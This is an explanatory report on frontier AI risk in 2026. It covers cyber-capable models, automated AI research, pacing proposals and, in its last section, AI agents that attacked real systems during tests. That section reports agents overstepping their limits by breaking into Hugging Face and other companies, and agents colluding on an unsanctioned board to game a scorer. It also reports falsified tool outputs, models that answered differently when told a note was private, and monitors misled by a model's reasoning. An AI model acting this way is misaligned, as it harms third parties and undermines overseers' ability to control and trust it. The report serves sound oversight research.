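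Researchers in OpenAI's programme have found similarly large numbers of flaws. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. The researchers also built working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. These exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it, so an outside attacker would first need another way in.

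More specialised training doesn't always help with the repair work. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks the cyber model scored lower because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports, which are less useful to an overworked maintainer.

### How long a head start lasts

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. For Mythos Preview, the window lasted about five months. In mid-August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that Z.ai initially limited it to trusted partners, but anyone could download it by early September.

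Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, much as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Even strong safeguards might not have lasted, since users can retrain a downloaded model. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

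Z.ai took five months to match the April model, which is within the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months overall. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show how long open models will take to match the stronger closed models released since. If the same five-month lag applied to GPT-6 Cyber, a comparable open-weight model would arrive around April 2027.

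Five months is long enough to repair a flaw that defenders find and report immediately. A patch takes about two weeks, and researchers customarily wait about another 45 days before publishing details so that users can install it. But at the rate of Glasswing's first five months, reporting the backlog of remaining findings in Anthropic's September total would take nearly four years, although many of them may not be worth reporting.

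Anthropic's figures count the patches that maintainers have written, not the computers that have received them, and the company says users often take a long time to install them. The 45-day custom allows for that delay but does not measure it. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, and a capable model shortens the time they need to exploit it.

Defenders who get early access to one model may still miss flaws that the next model can find. Mozilla had already fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview's help when GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious ones. Some of these may have been in newer code, but defenders will probably need to search again with each new generation of models.

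Some researchers doubt that the spread of these models is as dangerous as Anthropic suggests. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against the most urgent warnings, but a month is short, and victims seldom know which model an attacker used. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to argue against open-weight models.

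*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) supports restricting access to offensive AI even if attackers will soon have equivalent tools. It argues that defenders should develop offensive AI first, confine it to audited test networks, and use what it learns to train agents that only defend. It is doubtful that anyone could fully separate defensive from offensive ability, because an agent that finds a flaw for its owner has done much of an attacker's work. Partial separation may be possible, since Anthropic reports that many public models find plenty of flaws but exploit them less well than Mythos Preview.

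### Maintainers outside the large companies

Vetting also tends to favour wealthy, well-known organisations. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that early access helps large companies, but points out that their products depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets. Those projects may face attackers with automated tools before their maintainers have comparable help.

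The companies have responded with money and free services. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and OpenAI is giving more individual researchers early access to Astra for defensive work. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular scans for open-source projects and admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Smaller customers can also benefit indirectly. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a scheme that lets vetted security companies use OpenAI's models in the products they sell.

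These measures make access fairer, but a free scan can leave a volunteer maintainer with more reports and no more time to deal with them. Paying engineers to check reports and write patches would address the shortage of time more directly. Anthropic has made a start by partnering with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers process bug reports.

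## Judging whether AI can automate AI research

Vetting customers does little to reduce the risks of automated AI research, because the main user is the developer. AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare the training of later models. If models took over most of that work, each generation could take less time to develop than the one before. The dangerous ability combines the skills of a whole technical workforce, and the company wants its models to have nearly all of them.

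Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report described two risks from automating AI research. Very fast research under human control could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and models with dangerous goals of their own could cause a catastrophe. Both risks also apply to automated research on energy, robotics or weapons. At present, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it probably suits current models best, is easier to assess, and could make every other threat arrive sooner.

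Suppose a company expects its models to be capable of replacing weapons specialists in two years, and needs eighteen months to prepare safeguards. If AI progress doubles in speed and the preparation does not, the models will reach that level in one year, six months before the safeguards are ready. Models might speed up some of the preparation too, but hiring guards, installing secure hardware and passing laws would still take about as long as they do now.

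### Two years of progress in one

Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, either of two conditions crosses the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. For this second condition, automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so a doubling that came only from hiring or buying chips would not count.

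Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. In an ordinary year, a developer might use three times as much computing power and make its algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of its training would grow ninefold. At double the rate, two such years of progress would fit into one, so effective scale would have to grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Automated research can't make chips arrive much faster. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. So in this example, doubling the rate of overall progress means tripling the rate of algorithmic progress, the part that researchers control. Anthropic points out that doubling overall progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

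### From a task test to an outcome

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one by fully automating the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and the higher one by dramatically accelerating the growth of effective scale. The checkpoint for ruling out both was whether the model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed at those tasks was very unlikely to replace a researcher.

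This was an inability argument like the one in the cyber safety case, and it developed the same problem. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours. Anthropic still judged it far from automating research, but could no longer use the old checkpoint to show that.

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. In its review, METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other later evidence showed that the model could not do research independently in key fields.

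The doubling condition covers partial automation, and progress can't saturate the way a test can. But the condition may be triggered late, because a company that waits to observe a year of doubled progress will have been using the models responsible for months. Anthropic can reduce this delay by acting on the progress it expects, and it acknowledges that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

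### Research tasks and time horizons

Evaluators test research skill directly by giving a model a small, scored project, such as making a training program run faster, and comparing its result with an expert's. This measures engineering on a problem someone else chose, but much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing the problem and noticing when a promising result is wrong. These tests also become less informative as models' scores approach the maximum. In a thread that the LessWrong user wunan reposted, a critic noted that an Anthropic system card described all of the company's AI research tests as close to saturation.

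METR's time horizons measure how long a task takes people when a model succeeds at it 50 per cent of the time. They put many tasks on a common scale and can be extrapolated. If a model has a ten-hour horizon and horizons keep doubling about every four months, models will reach 160 hours, roughly a month of working time, sixteen months later. But a 160-hour horizon would not mean that a model could do a month of a researcher's job, because the model would still fail at half of the tasks of that length, and METR can measure horizons only on tasks where it can time people and score the result.

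METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

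One explanation is reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four broad measures at about the time developers began using much more of this training. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Time horizons are a good guide to automation if research consists mostly of checkable work, but if judgement is the bottleneck, they could rise for years without AI taking over the researchers' work.

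### Programmers who would not work without AI

Productivity trials avoid some of these problems by using real work. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to save time. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR soon had trouble repeating the measurement.

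METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and participants | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

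METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

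Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and nine hours on each of the other four, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 58. If the programmer keeps those four out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10 per cent instead of 42.

Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but even more people might then refuse to take part.

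Surveys need no control group, but the first trial showed that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) still surveyed technical workers, as an inexpensive but imperfect supplement to other evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's internal survey, asking what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

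Another approach is to work backwards from output. Anthropic reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026. In a note published by METR (2026) in July, Thomas Kwa estimated what this implied for research. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helped only with coding. Their output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, in a Cobb-Douglas model. This is a standard economic model in which more of one input can partly make up for a lack of another.

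If the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck, researchers could at most double their work even if coding took no time, since they would have twice as much time for everything else. They would then have no use for eight times as much code. Kwa concludes that the other half is not a strict bottleneck, but this conclusion depends on the new code being as valuable as the old. One reply to the note describes a team that can now try out many more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with the estimate.

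### Measuring progress by pretraining loss

All of this evidence concerns tasks or people. Anthropic's doubling condition concerns the pace of the whole field, and OpenAI has published an unusual record of that pace. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts:

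**loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n**

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39. Its *perplexity* would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives results for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. It proposes that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these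 figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

The ratio of seven is less informative than it looks. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fall should be averaged over the slow years and the fast months together, which gives a little under 0.05 a year and leaves no acceleration to explain. This explanation fits the public record well, but it doesn't rule out help from AI in the later months.

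Loss also doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. Lorica (2026) similarly notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. The sample of code was also small, and losses are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently.

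Broad capability indexes do not show a break in 2026 that matches the sudden fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which loss doesn't measure. Until somebody tests this hypothesis, a sudden fall in loss is weak evidence that models have improved at research just as suddenly.

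### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR has also tried to measure both parts of the doubling condition, the pace and its cause, from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

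Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

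Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on the report, suspects that the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, which had started to produce results there later than at OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained with this method to reason at length. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI doing the research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's speedup at first, but thinks AI explains most of the present pace.

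Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The difficulty is real, since a detailed account of how a company sped up its research would also show other developers how to do the same.

Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the doubling condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The interval around the estimate of 1.9 is too wide to show whether the true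 figure is above or below 2. But the policy requires only that AI's contribution be plausible, and by that standard Anthropic should be preparing as if it had crossed the threshold.

### More researchers and the same number of chips

Even if AI supplies far more research labour, progress might not speed up much. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and most of an AI company's experiments share the same limited supply of chips. If chips are the bottleneck, adding a thousand AI researchers will mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to run.

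Cotra thinks the labour supply has already grown enormously. Her argument runs backwards from doubled progress:

1. Computing power has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas model, the speed-up equals the square root of the increase in labour. Labour must therefore have grown four to nine times.
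3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

She describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day in the outside world, which is worth more than hiring nine more people per researcher. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is consistent with her estimate, but self-reports have been too high before. The second step of the argument also assumes much of what the two sides disagree about.

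The choice of model matters more as labour grows. In the table, computing power stays fixed and labour rises. The middle column uses a model in which labour is a poorer substitute for computing power. When labour is multiplied by L, total research effort in this model is 1 / (0.5/√L + 0.5)².

| Research labour | Chips are a strict bottleneck | Labour is a poor substitute | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
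| 2 times | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| No limit | 1.0 | 4.0 | No limit |

The second and third models' results agree when labour doubles, but with a hundred times the labour, one has nearly reached its ceiling while the other has no ceiling. Tripling research effort would take 42 times the labour in the middle model, compared with nine times under Cobb-Douglas, so Cotra's tenfold estimate could be far off even if she is right about the speed-up.

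Davidson (2026) similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI labour has doubled the pace of progress while the supply of chips grew as before, chips are not a strict bottleneck, though a bottleneck could still plausibly appear later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted evidence on this question too.

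Some algorithms also give large efficiency gains only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing. If much past progress came from such algorithms, it depended on the growing supply of chips, and software research alone could not repeat it. Davidson thinks this is only a small obstacle, because companies probably measure their algorithms' gains every few months, before the scale of training has changed much. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

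Davidson considers runaway acceleration possible but far from inevitable. He also points out that full automation would probably make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated further. That speedup alone would be enough for progress to outpace the safeguards in the earlier example.

### Safeguards when no output is harmful

A request to make a training run more efficient is ordinary work at an AI company, so it contains nothing for a classifier to flag or a model to refuse. Filtering the training data would mean removing material on machine learning and much of programming. The proposed safeguards apply to the company instead.

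The most familiar safeguard is protecting the model's parameters from theft. Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the industry and plans its own ambitious research projects to go further. Insiders are a greater concern here than with weapons, because employees use internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public products. Anthropic recommends controls that even the chief executive could not easily bypass.

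For internal monitoring, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles for how its models should behave. In an experiment that METR (2026) describes in a progress report, one model did a task while also pursuing a second task, and another model reviewed its actions. How often the reviewing model noticed the second task depended on the relative strength of the two models. This is a problem for monitoring a company's most capable model, because the company has no stronger model to review it. Anthropic also warns that models may by then be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, so reviewers would have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence.

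Outside review is meant to catch what the company misses or prefers not to see. Anthropic plans to have at least one independent party examine its reports on all of these measures. METR's visit shows that reviewers can get deep access and reach their own conclusions, but most of the key evidence is redacted, so the public has to take those conclusions largely on trust.

Slowing down would give all the other safeguards more time. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits for pretraining loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants shared measures, but argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. Lorica highlights two of them, that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning,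 which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

Developers could also cheat on a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear weaker than it was. They would still welcome a limit, preferably as part of a broader agreement.

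In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss would at best cut the speed of progress by about half. A company whose progress had already doubled in speed would then return to roughly the pace of 2025.

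## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while taking cybersecurity tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through many steps without a person guiding it. The companies had given the agents practice targets, and nobody had asked them to attack anyone else. In these cases the model itself was the actor, whereas most threat models assume that a person has the harmful aim and focus on how much a model helps.

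### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which a model must exploit a flawed program. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research later studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

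It began when one agent posted a message after deciding that its task had no legitimate solution. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had posted, and the agents had found a cheat that worked throughout the test. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they spent the next several days trying to make cheated answers look legitimate. Some ended their own runs early so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. According to their written reasoning, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or login details and computers that the group could share.

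More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, though all of these looked like trial runs that a reader would easily notice. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

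Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not cover its safeguards, the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI for information about the causes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended), difficult tasks with no safe way to give up, and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests.

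### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and disclosed a fourth incident in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that apply to the public versions.

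| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, in four separate runs | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
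| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its own target shut down | Investigated, wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, and stopped on recognising a real company |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it could not abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn that reading, saying that it trusted the models' own statements too much. It now sees two kinds of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the models' developers did not intend. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no coordination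 between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the exercise.

### When nobody asks for help

In threat models based on misuse, the danger begins after release, when malicious people can get access to the model. Company rules were based on the same assumption. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High threshold needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a model at the Critical threshold also needed them during development. Yet an unreleased model did most of the damage in July. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. In August, it acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model had tools.

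Uplift measurements don't capture this risk, because there is no human attacker for the model to help. Removing dangerous facts from the models would also have done little to prevent the attacks, because the agents relied on persistence, debugging and teamwork, which are skills that customers pay for.

A threat model with an AI actor needs evidence about capability, propensity and opportunity together. Opportunity means that the model's surroundings give it the connections, permissions and time to act. For an AI actor, N in the pathway formula is the number of runs, multiplied by the share of runs that offer an opening and by the chance that the model takes it, rather than the number of human attempts.

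Anthropic's figures show why none of these is enough alone. Its first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, however, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The first rate is probably so low because few runs combined an open connection with a task like that. More such runs would lead to more incidents, even if the model stayed the same.

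An attack rate measured on single agents can also be misleading when agents communicate. At the 0.07 per cent rate at which GPT-6 Cyber attacked forbidden services in OpenAI's test, 1,200 independent runs would have a 57 per cent chance of including at least one attack, and would rarely include more than a few. In July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents adopted it within hours. When agents can share methods like this, the chance that at least one misbehaves may matter more than the average rate.

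METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an earlier step towards this kind of assessment. It examines companies rather than single releases. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI. The report also drew on an exercise at Anthropic, described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A tester spent three weeks inside the company pretending to be a malicious Claude and looking for ways to run a copy of the model without getting caught. Such an exercise tests whether a malicious model would have the opportunity to do this. Because a human acts out the malicious intent, it can find a weakness before any model tries to use it.

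### Testing a model that suspects a test

Of the three, propensity is the hardest to measure, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 10 per cent of real situations that offer the chance, recognises 95 per cent of tests, and never attacks in a test it recognises. It would attack in only 0.5 per cent of tests, so a run of 100 tests would show no attacks 61 per cent of the time. If the model recognised none of the tests, the chance of seeing no attacks in 100 tests would be only about 1 in 38,000.

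Knowing that a test is simulated can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's replications, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might never do the same to a real company, or they might mistake a real company for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Only a test that is indistinguishable from reality could settle this, and the surest way to build one is to let the model attack real systems.

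Asking a model afterwards is not a reliable way to find out whether it may have caused real-world harm. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27 per cent when it was told that its answer was a private note that its operators would not read.

Evidence from actual use is better, but someone has to be monitoring the model at the right time to collect it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose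 much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and would benefit from more access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

### Pauses, monitoring and arguments before training

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed those workloads one by one. The August pause in reinforcement learning followed. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It also monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

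These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company ended all internet access during frontier training in October. By November, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

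Cutting the internet connection during tests protects real systems whatever the model's motives are. The drawback is that the company has less chance to see how the model behaves online, where customers will use it.

How well a monitor works depends on what it reads. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But another set of new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that the environment was a simulation and that no real harm was occurring, and the monitor reached the same conclusion from reading that reasoning. A monitor that could also check network records would be less likely to make this mistake.

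In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished model because the model changes during training, so an argument that was sound in the first week may be wrong by the fourth.

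Outside assessors plan to check parts of the argument. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for *subversion*, which means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question is important because finding no subversion in internal use means little if the monitors could not have seen it.

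METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but points out that it gives evaluators less than the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

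### Containment errors or misaligned goals

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he also concludes from Anthropic's disclosure that the outcome still depends on long-established security practice. Much supports this view. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and its models had false information about where they were.

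In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident did not start with an accidental connection and is hard to explain as a containment failure.

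Anthropic's researchers restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, stronger signs of a real target should have held it back. When the researchers added such signs just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. Separate copies of the model, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1 per cent of its actions.

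Other results are evidence against the idea that it wanted to do harm. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when placed three turns earlier. When the internal research model was offered a way to quit without penalty soon after its target disappeared, it quit every time.

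That model deserves less credit for stopping in the original incident. In reruns starting from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions about 94 per cent of the time. If whatever kept it going at first kept doing so, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

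"Misaligned goals" can mean that a model pursues its assigned goal with too little regard for others, or that it has its own aims, which it would pursue outside the test. The evidence from both companies supports the first meaning but gives little support to the second. Even so, an isolation error explains why a model could reach outsiders but not why it attacked them. Better isolation removes the opportunity during tests, but the same model is still prone to such attacks when a customer gives it a hard task and an internet connection.

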